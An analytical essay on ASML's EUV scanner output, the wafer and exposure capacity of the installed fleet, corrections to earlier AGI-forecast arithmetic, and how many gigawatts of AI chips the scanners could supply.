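ASML assembles an EUV scanner from large modules. According to Maas and colleagues, the first NXE:3800E consisted of a bottom module with the wafer stages, a middle module with the projection optics, a top module that holds and moves the mask, and the light source. ASML tests the modules, joins them and then tests the complete machine. By June 2023, nine months before the first delivery, it had put that first scanner together but was still integrating the parts. Later scanners of the same model should take much less time.

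The number of scanners ASML can finish in a year depends on how many it can assemble at once and how long each one takes:

scanners per year = places in the clean room ÷ years each scanner occupies a place

If each scanner occupied a place on the factory floor for six months (an illustrative figure), ASML would need about 33 places to build 65 scanners a year. Cutting that time to about three and a half months would let it build 110 a year in the same space.

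ASML seems to be planning something similar. Fouquet said that both 30% increases would fit into the company's existing clean rooms if it used the space better. JPMorgan's analysts thought after their meeting that the limiting factor was assembly speed rather than the supply chain. The company may need more room to go much beyond 110. It began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, probably too late to add many scanners in 2028.

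To build more scanners, ASML needs more parts from its suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that carry light from the source to the wafer. By Shintake's count each scanner needs ten, so 65 scanners need 650 and 110 need 1,100. The projection optics are also specific to each model. Dassen said ASML would stop building the NXE:3600D around the end of 2026 because it would have no Zeiss optics left for that model. ASML therefore can't relieve a shortage in 2027 by making more of the older model.

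Collectors and other light-source parts wear out, so demand for them grows with the whole fleet of scanners, not just with the number of new ones. JPMorgan's account suggests that neither optics nor light sources are the tightest constraint now, but that could change if ASML speeds up assembly.

Each scanner also needs a trained crew to install it. If each installation takes six months, ASML would have about 33 under way at once in 2026 and 55 in 2028, so it would need about two thirds more installers or a faster procedure. In the ASML video interview released with the July results, Fouquet partly credited the installation teams for the higher deliveries of 2026 and said the company was expanding its teams.

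High-NA scanners use many of the same modules as standard EUV scanners, but Fouquet told analysts in July that ASML was not cutting High-NA supply to build more standard scanners. ASML sold only one High-NA scanner in the second quarter of 2026, so it would have gained little by cutting that supply.

### Why ASML missed its 2023 plan

In the 2023 slides, Maas and colleagues wrote that ASML planned to ship 90 standard EUV scanners a year by 2025 or 2026. It sold 44 in 2025 (48 including High-NA scanners) and expects about 65 standard ones in 2026. Under its current plans, it will first pass 90 in 2028.

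Faster scanners explain at most part of the gap. In July 2025, Dassen said that customers needed fewer machines to get the capacity they wanted because the NXE:3800E was so productive. But ASML already expected faster scanners when it planned for 90, since the slides with that plan listed the NXE:3800E at 220 wafers per hour and a successor at 250. Even if the planners had assumed the slower NXE:3600D, 90 of those have the same rated capacity as 65 NXE:3800Es, and ASML sold only 44 standard scanners.

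Weak demand was probably the main reason. The chip industry was in a downturn in 2023, and the recovery was uneven. ASML's annual report for 2025 says that early that year AI benefited only a few of its customers, while demand for other chips was weak. Tariffs made some customers wary of investing in large new factories. Among contract chipmakers, TSMC was far ahead, and some of its rivals were only beginning to recover. JPMorgan's analysts reported that Intel would become "a meaningful customer again" in 2027, which implies that it had not been one for some time.

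ASML appears to have slowed its expansion when the orders did not come, which left it with less capacity when demand picked up. If it had built the capacity for 90 scanners and left it idle, it could have shipped more than 65 in 2026, when customers were asking for more machines. Fouquet said that reaching 65 had taken a lot of work.

ASML's more recent forecasts have been too low. In July 2025, Fouquet could not confirm that the company would grow in 2026. In its annual report for 2025, ASML forecast sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for 2026, and by October of that year it expected €44 billion to €45 billion. The midpoint of the forecast rose 22% in less than a year.

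Given errors of this size in both directions, 110 scanners in 2028 is best treated as the middle of a range, perhaps from 90 to 120. The uncertainty has little effect on chip output in 2028. If installation takes six months, 15 more scanners shipped evenly over the year would raise the average number at work in 2028 by only about two, and most of their output would come in 2029 and later. Some forecasts for 2030 use a figure of 700 scanners. At 110 a year, the total shipped would reach that number early in 2030.

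### Who gets the scanners

The main buyers are TSMC, Samsung and Intel for logic, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for DRAM. Export controls keep EUV scanners out of China, so the roughly 20% of ASML's sales made there are for other equipment and services.

ASML reports how its system sales divide between logic and memory, but the figures cover all its machines, not just EUV scanners. In 2025, logic accounted for €16.1 billion and memory for €8.4 billion, or 34% of the total, down from 39% in 2024. Memory's share was 49% in the second quarter of 2026. For all of 2026, ASML expected memory sales to grow by more than 75% and advanced logic sales by more than 25%. If memory sales grew by 75% and all logic sales by 25%, memory's share for the year would be about 42%.

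DRAM's share of EUV scanners is probably lower than memory's share of machine sales. Memory sales include machines for flash memory, which does not use EUV, and a DRAM wafer needs far fewer EUV exposures than an advanced logic wafer. On the other hand, logic sales also include machines for older kinds of chips that don't use EUV. A reasonable guess is that DRAM makers get a third to two fifths of new EUV scanners. Their share of the installed base is probably smaller, because they have only recently begun to use EUV for more of their layers.

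TSMC had about half of the world's EUV scanners in 2021. If it has received 45% to 50% of all deliveries, it had roughly 140 to 160 at the end of 2025. TD Cowen estimated that TSMC would get 38 of the 88 scanners delivered in 2027, or 43%, although TSMC wants 45, which would be 51%. The bank also expected TSMC to raise its capital spending from $56–60 billion in 2026 to $80 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028, partly to expand 3 nm production in Taiwan and Arizona.

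TD Cowen's numbers are compatible with the guess for DRAM. If DRAM makers took 29 to 35 of the 88 scanners, 15 to 21 would be left for Intel, Samsung's logic fabs and newcomers. One possible newcomer is Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, which JPMorgan lists as a developing customer.

How scanners are divided among owners also affects how many wafers the same number of scanners produces worldwide. As long as TSMC keeps its scanners busier than other owners do, a scanner that goes to another owner adds less to world output than it would at TSMC.

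## Calculating the ceiling on advanced wafers

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used the number of EUV scanners to estimate how many wafers the world could devote to AI. They wanted to know whether chipmakers could supply enough silicon for AI systems to do a large share of human work by 2043. They assumed that a scanner processes 160 wafers per hour, runs 84% of the time and exposes each wafer 20 times:

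160 × 8,760 × 0.84 ÷ 20 = about 59,000 wafers per scanner per year

One estimate put the number of scanners in 2022 at about 150 and concluded that half of them, if switched to Nvidia's AI processors, could produce about 2 million wafers a year. The 2 million figure is an arithmetic error, because 75 scanners making 59,000 wafers a year each would produce 4.4 million, and all 150 would produce 8.8 million.

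The error matters because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the 2 million to check another estimate. They had added TSMC's reported capacity of 150,000 5 nm wafers a month to their guess of 30,000 for Samsung, which comes to 2.16 million a year. They wrote that the close match gave them greater confidence. The corrected scanner calculation gives twice that figure from only half the scanners.

They then wrote that at this rate it would take 20 years to make one processor for every person on Earth, which doesn't fit the figure of 2 million wafers a year either. With the 50 processors per wafer that they assume elsewhere, it would take about 80 years. Doing it in 20 would require about 8 million wafers a year, close to what their inputs give for all 150 scanners. They may have mixed up two versions of the calculation.

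### Testing the inputs

Correcting the arithmetic makes the estimate less realistic. At 1.18 million exposures per scanner, 150 scanners would make 177 million exposures a year. ASML's customers made about 52 million in 2022, so the inputs are too high by a factor of 3.4.

About a sixth of the scanners shipped were still being installed, and only about 126 were working on average, which accounts for a factor of 1.19. The assumed speed accounts for another factor of 1.19, because 160 wafers per hour was the rating of the fastest model then in use, while the average was about 135.

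The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from the 84% uptime figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the rated speed by uptime, which assumes that a scanner exposes wafers at full speed whenever it is able to run. The scanners in use in 2022 averaged only about 35% of their rated speed because of idle time, experiments and high exposure doses.

The figure of 20 exposures per wafer also fits the comparison poorly. It comes from an article about TSMC's plan to use fewer EUV layers at 3 nm, but the capacity estimate is for 5 nm wafers, which need about 14.

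The stated result is nearly correct when calculated from the recorded exposures and the right count of 14 per wafer. Half of 52 million exposures, divided by 14, gives 1.9 million N5 wafers. The capacity estimate is also consistent with these figures, since 2.16 million wafers with 14 exposures each would have used 30 million exposures, or 58% of the year's total. The original calculation doesn't show these steps. The error has little effect on the paper's estimate of a 51% chance that chipmakers will produce enough wafers, because that estimate depends mostly on guesses about future needs and growth.

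In a footnote, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use different inputs for a fab with ten scanners: 150 wafers per hour (they write "per minute", an obvious slip), 15 exposures per wafer and 5,000 hours of production a year. The fab would make 500,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 per scanner. This is close to the main text's 59,000 but gives that figure little support, because the inputs differ. The footnote's inputs imply 750,000 exposures per scanner, 36% fewer than the main text, and a lower number of exposures per wafer offsets most of that difference. For 150 scanners, they give 113 million exposures, still more than twice the 2022 total.

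### A ceiling for 2026

An average of about 300 standard EUV scanners were available for production in 2026, not counting research machines and those awaiting installation. The number of exposures they can make depends partly on their rated speed. The roughly 180 scanners shipped up to 2022 probably average about 140 wafers per hour, the 90 or so from 2023 and 2024 about 175, and the 44 from 2025 about 215, which gives an overall average of about 160.

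That may be slightly low, because owners keep upgrading their machines. In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen said that revenue from service and upgrades had beaten the company's forecast by €400 million that quarter, mainly because of upgrades.

At 160 wafers per hour around the clock, one scanner would make 1.4 million exposures a year, and 300 would make 420 million, which is the rated ceiling. The table gives low, middle and high estimates of the practical ceiling for logic wafers, and each column combines the values that lead to that level of output.

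| Input | Low output | Middle | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners at work | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Exposures per tool-year | 500,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of scanners printing logic | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| EUV exposures per logic wafer | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| Logic wafers per year | 3.6 million | 7.9 million | 15 million |

The low value for exposures per tool-year is based on the assumption that today's scanners achieve 35% of rated speed, as scanners did in 2022. The middle value is slightly below the 55% implied by ASML's 45,000-wafer rule, because older scanners have weaker light sources and lose more speed at high doses. The high value is 71% of rated speed, slightly below the 76% reached in the record week in 2022. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed an even higher value, 1.18 million, although their 160 wafers per hour is now about right for the average scanner.

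The logic share is less certain. Memory makers accounted for 34% of ASML's sales of machines of all kinds in 2025 and, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, 40% of outstanding orders at the end of that year. Their share of the EUV scanners already in fabs is probably no higher than 40%, so 60% is a cautious value for logic. The high value of 80% applies if DRAM still takes only about a fifth of EUV capacity, roughly its estimated share in 2022.

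The middle value for exposures per wafer comes from ASML's 2024 investor day, where *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending* (Harchandani, 2024) put the 2025 average for advanced logic at 19 to 21. The low-output case uses 25, the number of exposures in TSMC's first N3 process, and the high-output case uses 16, the average for the mix of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers made in 2025.

Including High-NA scanners would hardly change the result, because all the wafers they had exposed by mid-2026 amount to less than 1% of what the standard scanners can expose in a year at the middle value.

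### Which input matters most

In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their middle values. For the number of scanners, the low end of the range allows for retiring the oldest machines, and the high end allows for using the research machines for production.

| Input changed | Range | Logic wafers per year (millions) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per tool-year | 500,000 to 1,000,000 | 5.3 to 10.5 | 2.0 |
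| EUV exposures per wafer | 25 to 16 | 6.3 to 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Share of scanners printing logic | 60% to 80% | 6.8 to 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Scanners at work | 280 to 320 | 7.4 to 8.4 | 1.1 |

The estimate depends most on exposures per tool-year, the input outsiders know least about because ASML stopped publishing exposure totals for its standard scanners in 2023. The number of scanners gets the most news coverage but matters least to the estimate for the current year. A new exposure total from ASML would improve the estimate far more than a better count of scanners.

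The first table's extremes, 3.6 and 15 million, require all three uncertain inputs to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a more reasonable range is about 5 to 12 million. This range comes from adding the squares of the errors on a logarithmic scale, the usual method for quantities that are multiplied together. The errors may not be fully independent, though. The newest nodes have more layers that need a lot of light, which slow the scanners down, and they also need more exposures per wafer, so the estimates of scanner speed and exposures per wafer could both be too optimistic.

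### Why the ceiling is in exposures

Chipmakers decide which wafers to use their scanners' exposures on. At the middle values, the logic scanners can make 157.5 million exposures a year. If they all worked on a single process, output would be as follows.

| Process | EUV exposures per wafer | Wafers per year (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N5 | 14 | 11.3 |
| TSMC N3E | 19 | 8.3 |
| TSMC N2 | 20 to 28 | 5.6 to 7.9 |
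| TSMC N3 (N3B) | 25 | 6.3 |

The same machines can thus make 11 million wafers or fewer than 6 million. A maximum number of "advanced wafers" means little without the process or the number of exposures.

For a mix of products, the average number of exposures per wafer must be weighted by each product's share of wafers, not its share of scanner time. Suppose the 300 scanners make 225 million exposures a year, split equally between logic wafers that need 20 exposures and DRAM wafers that need five. The scanners can process 5.6 million logic wafers and 22.5 million DRAM wafers, or 28.1 million in total, with an average of eight exposures each. Weighting by scanner time would give an average of 12.5 exposures and a total of only 18 million wafers.

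By the same figures, moving 10% of the scanners from logic to DRAM would cut annual output of logic wafers by 1.1 million and raise that of DRAM wafers by 4.5 million.

Even exposures are not a perfect unit, because those at high doses take longer, but without knowing the doses outsiders have no better one.

High-NA EUV complicates the count for future years. *Business model and capital allocation strategy* (Dassen, 2024) gives ASML's forecast of 25 to 30 EUV exposures per advanced logic wafer in 2030, including four to six on High-NA scanners. These totals count each High-NA exposure as two standard ones. If the four to six are passes through a High-NA scanner, they make up eight to twelve of the total, which leaves 17 or 18 standard exposures, slightly fewer than in 2025. Dividing the output of standard scanners alone by 25 or 30 would then underestimate the number of wafers. But ASML's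 forecast assumed that high-volume logic production would use High-NA from 2026, and TSMC does not plan to start using it until 2030.

### An early test of the method

One can check the method in reverse by multiplying the number of wafers that fabs make by the number of exposures each wafer needs, then comparing the result with ASML's recorded total. Jones used this multiplication in the forecast from around 2018.

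| Year | Exposures forecast by Jones (millions) | Exposures recorded (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.4 | 6 |
| 2020 | 18.7 | 16 |
| 2021 | 32.6 | 33 |

The totals are very close, but this is weak evidence that the individual inputs are right, because some large errors must have cancelled out in the 2021 forecast. More than half of the exposures forecast for that year, 17.5 million, came from 1.94 million wafers made on 7 nm and similar processes, with nine EUV layers each. TSMC's N7+ had only four or five. Jones also assumed that Intel would adopt EUV for its 10 nm process in 2019, but Intel waited for a later node. On the other hand, the forecast had too few exposures for each N5 wafer and left out DRAM.

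### Checking the method against 2022

For 2022, the table uses reported capacities instead of forecasts. *The EUV Divide and Intel Foundry Services* (Jones, 2022) put TSMC's 5 nm capacity at 120,000 wafers a month at the end of 2021. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used 150,000, a rumoured figure from April 2022. The table uses the midpoint, 135,000. For Samsung, it uses Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure of 60,000 wafers a month for 5 nm and 7 nm combined, and assumes ten exposures per wafer, a rough average of Jones's layer counts for the two generations.

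The DRAM figures are less certain. Jones reports that Samsung used EUV for one layer in one generation of DRAM and five in the next, and that SK hynix had also started to use it. The DRAM volumes below are assumptions, as is the volume for TSMC's N6 and N7+.

| Product | Wafers per month | EUV exposures per wafer | Exposures in 2022 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 5 nm | 135,000 | 14 | 22.7 |
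| TSMC N6 and N7+ | 50,000 (assumed) | 5 | 3.0 |
| Samsung 5 nm and 7 nm | 60,000 | 10 | 7.2 |
| DRAM with five EUV layers | 100,000 (assumed) | 5 | 6.0 |
| DRAM with one EUV layer | 200,000 (assumed) | 1 | 2.4 |
| Total | | | 41 |

The total is 79% of the 52 million exposures that ASML's customers made, a gap of about 11 million. Some gap is expected, because Maas and colleagues count all wafers exposed, which presumably includes rework, test wafers and development. If rework and test wafers made up 5% of the recorded exposures, they would account for about 2.6 million of the gap.

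Much of the remainder may have been at TSMC. TSMC's share of cumulative exposures in 2021 was 65%. If it made the same share of the year's exposures, it made about 34 million, compared with 26 million in the table. It was preparing its N3 process at the time, which would have used scanners without adding to 5 nm output. It may also have made more N6 wafers than the table assumes.

The check relies on too many assumptions to confirm any one layer count, but it does rule out the inputs of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. To use 177 million exposures, the fabs would have had to make more than four times as many wafers as the table shows.

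### Checking the method against 2025

Epoch AI's *Methodology* allows a similar check for 2025. Epoch AI divided TSMC's quarterly revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, $20,000 for 3 nm and $17,500 for 5 nm. It then scaled the results up to world output by assuming that TSMC makes 90% of wafers at 5 nm and below. Its quarterly estimates add up to 1.42 million 3 nm wafers and 2.41 million 5 nm wafers in 2025.

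SemiAnalysis's own count of TSMC's 3 nm wafers for the year is about 7% lower than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggests that the fixed wafer price it uses may be too low in some quarters, which would make its counts too high. The 7% difference is small compared with the uncertainty about exposures.

At an average of 20 exposures per 3 nm wafer and 14 per 5 nm wafer, these wafers needed about 62 million exposures, or 16 each. The 3 nm average allows for some wafers made on the original N3 process alongside N3E. Wafers from N6 and similar processes also need EUV exposures. If there were 2 million of them with five exposures each, they added 10 million, bringing the total for logic to 72 million.

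The method used for 2026 gives about 258 scanners available for production in 2025. If 70% of them printed logic, those scanners averaged about 400,000 exposures each, or 30% of what they could have made at their rated speed. That is below the low value in the ceiling table.

TSMC did better than that average. Its 3 nm and 5 nm wafers needed about 56 million exposures, or up to 66 million if it also made all the N6-type wafers. It probably had 123 to 137 scanners in use, so each averaged between 410,000 and 540,000 exposures. The other logic makers had about 50 scanners and, on Epoch AI's assumption, made only 10% of the wafers, or little more than 120,000 exposures per scanner. Some of those scanners were probably idle because orders were lacking or new processes weren't ready. The assumed 10% share could also be too low.

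The figure for TSMC could be too low for several reasons. Epoch AI counts only finished 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, which leaves out the scanners' work on N2. Analysts may also underestimate the number of exposures per wafer. If TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers all needed 20 exposures, its scanners would have averaged about 530,000 exposures each, not counting any N6 wafers.

Still, neither check shows fabs reaching the middle value of 750,000 exposures per tool-year. The 2025 figures fit the low value of 500,000 much better, even for TSMC, which had more reason than its rivals to keep its scanners busy. With 500,000 and the other inputs at their middle values, the ceiling for 2026 is 5.3 million logic wafers with 20 exposures each. About 5 million is therefore the better number for forecasts based on what fabs have demonstrated. The 8 million is an estimate of what the same scanners could do with steady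 orders, good maintenance and no other shortages.

### Why ASML's averages cannot cover every wafer

A simpler calculation multiplies ASML's own figures without these steps. For 2025, Harchandani projected demand of 0.7 million advanced logic wafers a month, averaging about 20 EUV exposures each, and 1.7 million DRAM wafers a month, averaging about five. That gives 168 million exposures a year for logic and 102 million for DRAM, or 270 million in total.

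The DRAM figure is impossible for the scanners that existed. If DRAM makers had 30% of the 258 scanners, or 77, each would have had to make 1.3 million exposures in the year, which an average scanner at the time could reach only by running nonstop at its full rated speed. At 500,000 exposures each, 77 scanners could process about 640,000 DRAM wafers a month with five exposures per wafer, or 38% of the world's demand. The count of five exposures per wafer must therefore apply only to newer generations of DRAM, and many other wafers must have used little EUV or none. China's DRAM makers, for example, can't buy EUV scanners.

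The published average for logic, 19 to 21 EUV exposures per wafer, has a similar problem. ASML defines advanced logic as 7 nm and below, and its projected demand of 0.7 million wafers a month comes to 8.4 million a year. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 million a year for 5 nm and 3 nm together. If ASML's projection was roughly right, more than half of the wafers were from 7 nm processes, which use about five EUV exposures or none. The average over all 8.4 million would then be between seven and ten. The published figure makes sense as an average for the newest processes, which is how the ceiling table uses it.

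### Growth during the year

Excluding about 15 research machines, an average of about 367 scanners should be in use in 2027 and 452 in 2028. Their average rated speed should rise to about 169 wafers per hour in 2027 and 180 in 2028 as newer models are added.

If scanners keep running at the same share of their rated output as in the middle case, the ceiling for logic and DRAM together rises from 225 million exposures in 2026 to about 290 million in 2027 and 380 million in 2028. If logic gets 70% of the 2028 exposures and uses 20 per wafer, that would allow 13.4 million logic wafers. If logic's share fell to 65% and the spread of N2 raised the average to 22 exposures per wafer, it would allow 11.3 million. All of these figures would be a third lower if they were based on the 500,000 exposures that fabs have come close to demonstrating, adjusted for faster scanners.

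If a wafer spends six months in the fab, its average EUV exposure might come three months before it is finished. When capacity grows by 29% a year, as it would between 2026 and 2027, this three-month lag makes the number of wafers finished in a year about 6% lower than an estimate based on that year's exposures. For the same reason, dividing one year's shipments by that year's scanners slightly understates how busy the scanners were.

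### From wafers to good dies

The number of working chips on a wafer depends on the size of each die and on the yield. For a 300 mm wafer, a common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

dies per wafer = 70,686 ÷ A − 942 ÷ √(2A)

A is the die's area and 70,686 is the wafer's area, both in square millimetres. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the wafer's edge. Larger dies waste more of the edge because they fit a round wafer less neatly.

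Large dies also catch more defects. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, the yield is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here D is the number of defects per unit of area. The table assumes 0.1 per square centimetre, an illustrative value.

| Die area (mm²) | Whole dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Good silicon per wafer (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 640 | 90% | 579 | 579 |
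| 400 | 143 | 67% | 96 | 384 |
| 800 | 64 | 45% | 29 | 232 |

An 800 mm² die is close to the largest that fits into one field of a standard EUV scanner. A wafer of such dies takes the same number of exposures as a wafer of 100 mm² dies on the same process, but yields only 40% as much good silicon. Improving yield therefore matters most for the largest chips. With the same scanner time, halving the defect density would raise the output of 800 mm² dies by about half, but that of 100 mm² dies by only 5%.

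Designers can also make large chips tolerate defects by including more processing units than the product needs and switching off the faulty ones. The fab can then sell many dies that the formula counts as lost. The 75% yield that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for 64 processors per wafer is therefore possible. If every defect ruined a die, that yield would require a defect density about a third of the table's.

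They multiplied their 48 good dies per wafer by 500,000 wafers and concluded that a fab with ten scanners could make 24 million Nvidia A100 processors a year. If each scanner instead made 340,000 exposures a year, the average for shipped scanners in 2022, the same fab would make about 11 million, still assuming their 15 exposures per wafer. The A100 was an odd example to choose because TSMC makes it on its N7 process, which doesn't use EUV.

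## From wafers to AI chips and gigawatts

AI companies often state the size of their plans in gigawatts, the electrical power their data centres will draw. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt of computing a week by 2030. In the March 2026 interview, Patel estimated that the world would have about 700 EUV scanners in 2030, which could supply chips for 200 gigawatts a year if they made only AI hardware.

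### Patel's calculation

Patel started with a data centre full of Nvidia's Rubin processors, which Nvidia planned to release in late 2026. One gigawatt of these systems takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Patel estimated 20 EUV exposures for each 3 nm wafer and about 2 million for the whole gigawatt. The table gives the remaining figures, using the analysts' count of 14 exposures for N5.

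| Wafers | Number per gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | EUV exposures per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 14 | 84,000 |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 4.8 (what remains) | 816,000 |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2,000,000 |

The remainder of about five exposures per DRAM wafer matches the five layers that the Korean press reports for SK hynix's newest DRAM.

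Memory accounts for two fifths of the exposures because Rubin systems use so much of it. Some of this memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit next to the processor. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an article from Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times in the generation introduced in 2026. Each CPU in a Rubin system also has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

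Patel assumed that a scanner processes 75 wafers per hour and is up 90% of the time:

75 × 8,760 × 0.9 = about 591,000 exposures per scanner per year

A gigawatt therefore needs the yearly output of 3.4 scanners, which Patel rounded to 3.5. Dividing 700 scanners by 3.5 gives the 200 gigawatts. Without the rounding, the answer is 207 gigawatts.

This is an annual rate of production, so the same 3.5 scanners can supply another gigawatt each following year. Patel put the scanners' price at $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the gigawatt of data centre they make possible each year.

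### Are 75 wafers an hour and 700 scanners realistic?

Seventy-five wafers per hour is about a third of the NXE:3800E's rated speed and a little under half of the average rating of scanners in use in 2026, about 160. Since 90% is roughly the share of time a scanner can run, the rate of 75 must include all other losses, such as those from high doses and waiting for wafers. Multiplying the two gives an average of 67.5 exposures an hour around the clock.

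Patel's figure of 591,000 exposures per scanner per year is reasonable for busy fabs, if slightly optimistic. No large group of scanners is known to have achieved it. The average scanner made about 340,000 exposures in 2022, and TSMC's probably made between 410,000 and 540,000 each in 2025. But today's scanners are faster than those of 2022, and Patel's figure is only half of what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed.

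Patel got to 700 scanners by starting with the 250 to 300 already in fabs and adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and more each year after that, up to 100 in 2030. That gives a total of 680 to 730 at the end of 2030. If installation takes six months, they would not all be running until the middle of 2031.

ASML has since raised its plans. At 110 scanners a year from 2028, its total deliveries would reach 700 in early 2030, so Patel's figure is now a good estimate for that year.

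### Checking the wafers per gigawatt

The figure of 55,000 wafers at 3 nm is harder to verify. Chiam and colleagues estimated that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin processors if it reallocated a quarter of the 437,000 wafers it planned to use for smartphone chips in 2026, which works out to 6.4 processors per wafer. At this rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 processors, each accounting for 2.8 kilowatts of the gigawatt.

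That amount of power is plausible. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* allowed 1.7 kilowatts for an H100, Nvidia's leading AI processor of 2023, which has one large die, while a Rubin has two. However, both wafer estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement does little to confirm them.

The 6.4 processors per wafer seem low. Those processors contain about 13 large dies, while a wafer would yield about 29 good 800 mm² dies at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. Other chips probably explain part of the difference, because Nvidia also makes the CPUs and some of the network chips for these systems at 3 nm. Rubin's yield may also be worse than this example assumes. If neither explains the whole gap, Patel's figure is too high. With 35,000 wafers instead of 55,000, a gigawatt would need 1.6 million exposures, and 700 scanners could supply about 260 gigawatts a year.

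### What the 200 gigawatts leave out

Patel said in the interview that not all the scanners would be used for AI, because phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need advanced chips. Altman's 52 gigawatts a year would take about 180 scanners, or a quarter of the total. Patel considered that share reasonable for OpenAI.

The calculation also assumes that every scanner stays in use until 2030. The 85 production models that ASML had shipped by the end of 2020 will be about ten years old or more in 2030.

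Patel left out improvements in scanner speed to keep the numbers simple. If the scanners delivered in 2029 are rated at about 250 wafers per hour, the average rating in 2030 will be around 200, a quarter higher than in 2026. Output per scanner would also rise by a quarter if doses and idle time stayed the same.

The number of exposures per gigawatt could also change, because TSMC's N2 process may need more exposures than N3E and future processors will come with more memory. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, the next version, to have about four times as much HBM as Rubin. Rubin Ultra has twice as many processor dies, so HBM per die would roughly double.

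The table starts from the unrounded 207 gigawatts and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Gigawatts per year from all scanners |
|---|---|
| None | 207 |
| 500,000 exposures per scanner, near the best that TSMC has shown | 175 |
| 25% more exposures per scanner | 259 |
| The 85 oldest scanners retire | 182 |
| 25 exposures per advanced logic wafer instead of 20 | 182 |
| Seven exposures per DRAM wafer | 174 |
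| Twice as many DRAM wafers per gigawatt | 147 |
| Half of the scanners make AI hardware | 103 |

No single change alters the result by more than about 30%, except a change in the share of scanners that serve AI. The larger problem is that 200 gigawatts would require far more than scanners. At Patel's rates, it would take 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, nearly eight times what the world made in 2025, and 34 million DRAM wafers. ASML's forecast of total DRAM demand in 2025 was about 20 million wafers.

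### Gigawatts measure power, not computing

Newer chips do more computing per gigawatt. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, measures computing in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing performance of one H100. It estimates that a data centre needed 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and will need 0.55 in 2027. At those rates, one gigawatt would run about 770,000 H100-equivalents with 2023 chips and 1.8 million with 2027 chips.

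Even H100-equivalents don't capture all of the improvement. According to Patel, Blackwell performed about 20 times as well as its predecessor Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, when both ran certain Chinese language models at 100 tokens (pieces of text) per second. Both generations use the same process node, and much of Blackwell's advantage came from faster connections between the chips. Two wafers with the same number of EUV exposures can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for AI.

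A limit in gigawatts can even move in the opposite direction from computing capacity. If a designer halves the power a chip draws without changing its size or speed, the scanners still make as many chips and those chips do as much computing, but they add up to half as many gigawatts. Patel's figure of 200 gigawatts therefore depends on how much power the Rubin chips from each wafer draw.

So far, power per wafer has risen. Dean's figures imply that an H100-sized piece of silicon accounted for about 0.86 kilowatts of data centre power in 2023 and will account for 1.3 kilowatts in 2027. If the rise continues after Rubin, the scanners will support more than 200 gigawatts, but part of the increase will come from chips that draw more power rather than from a larger number of chips.

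The choice of unit also affects comparisons between countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts China's share of the world's AI computing at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

Forecasters may also mean different things by a gigawatt of chips. The energy-data company Enverus expects the world to produce 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35, according to a release carried by EnergyNow (2026). It expects AI to take about 30% of all EUV exposures by then. At the same ratio, using every exposure for AI would yield about 83 gigawatts, well under half of Patel's figure.

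Much of the difference may come from the company counting only the power of the chips themselves, and not the cooling, networking and other equipment around them. It puts production in 2023 at 1.2 gigawatts, while Dean's estimates for that year, 2 million H100-equivalents at 1.3 kilowatts each, come to 2.6. Scaling the 83 gigawatts up by the same ratio gives 180, fairly close to Patel's 200.

### How much of the supply AI chips use

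Epoch AI has estimated how many logic wafers at 5 nm and below, and how much HBM and CoWoS packaging, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2024 and 2025. CoWoS is TSMC's method of packaging processors and HBM together on a thin slice of silicon.

For each type of chip, Epoch AI estimated the number made, mainly from company revenue, and converted it into wafers:

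logic wafers = chips made ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

"Chips per wafer" allows for processors with more than one die. The last term accounts for packaging faults, which also ruin the working dies inside. For example, if a wafer holds enough dies for 32 processors, 60% of the dies work, and 95% of the packages succeed, a million processors would take about 55,000 wafers.

Revenue excludes chips that a company has made but not sold, so Epoch AI added those separately. They include roughly 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20 processors that US export restrictions left unsold in April 2025, and about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of that year. Epoch AI also counted each chip's components at the time factories made them, assuming that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold.

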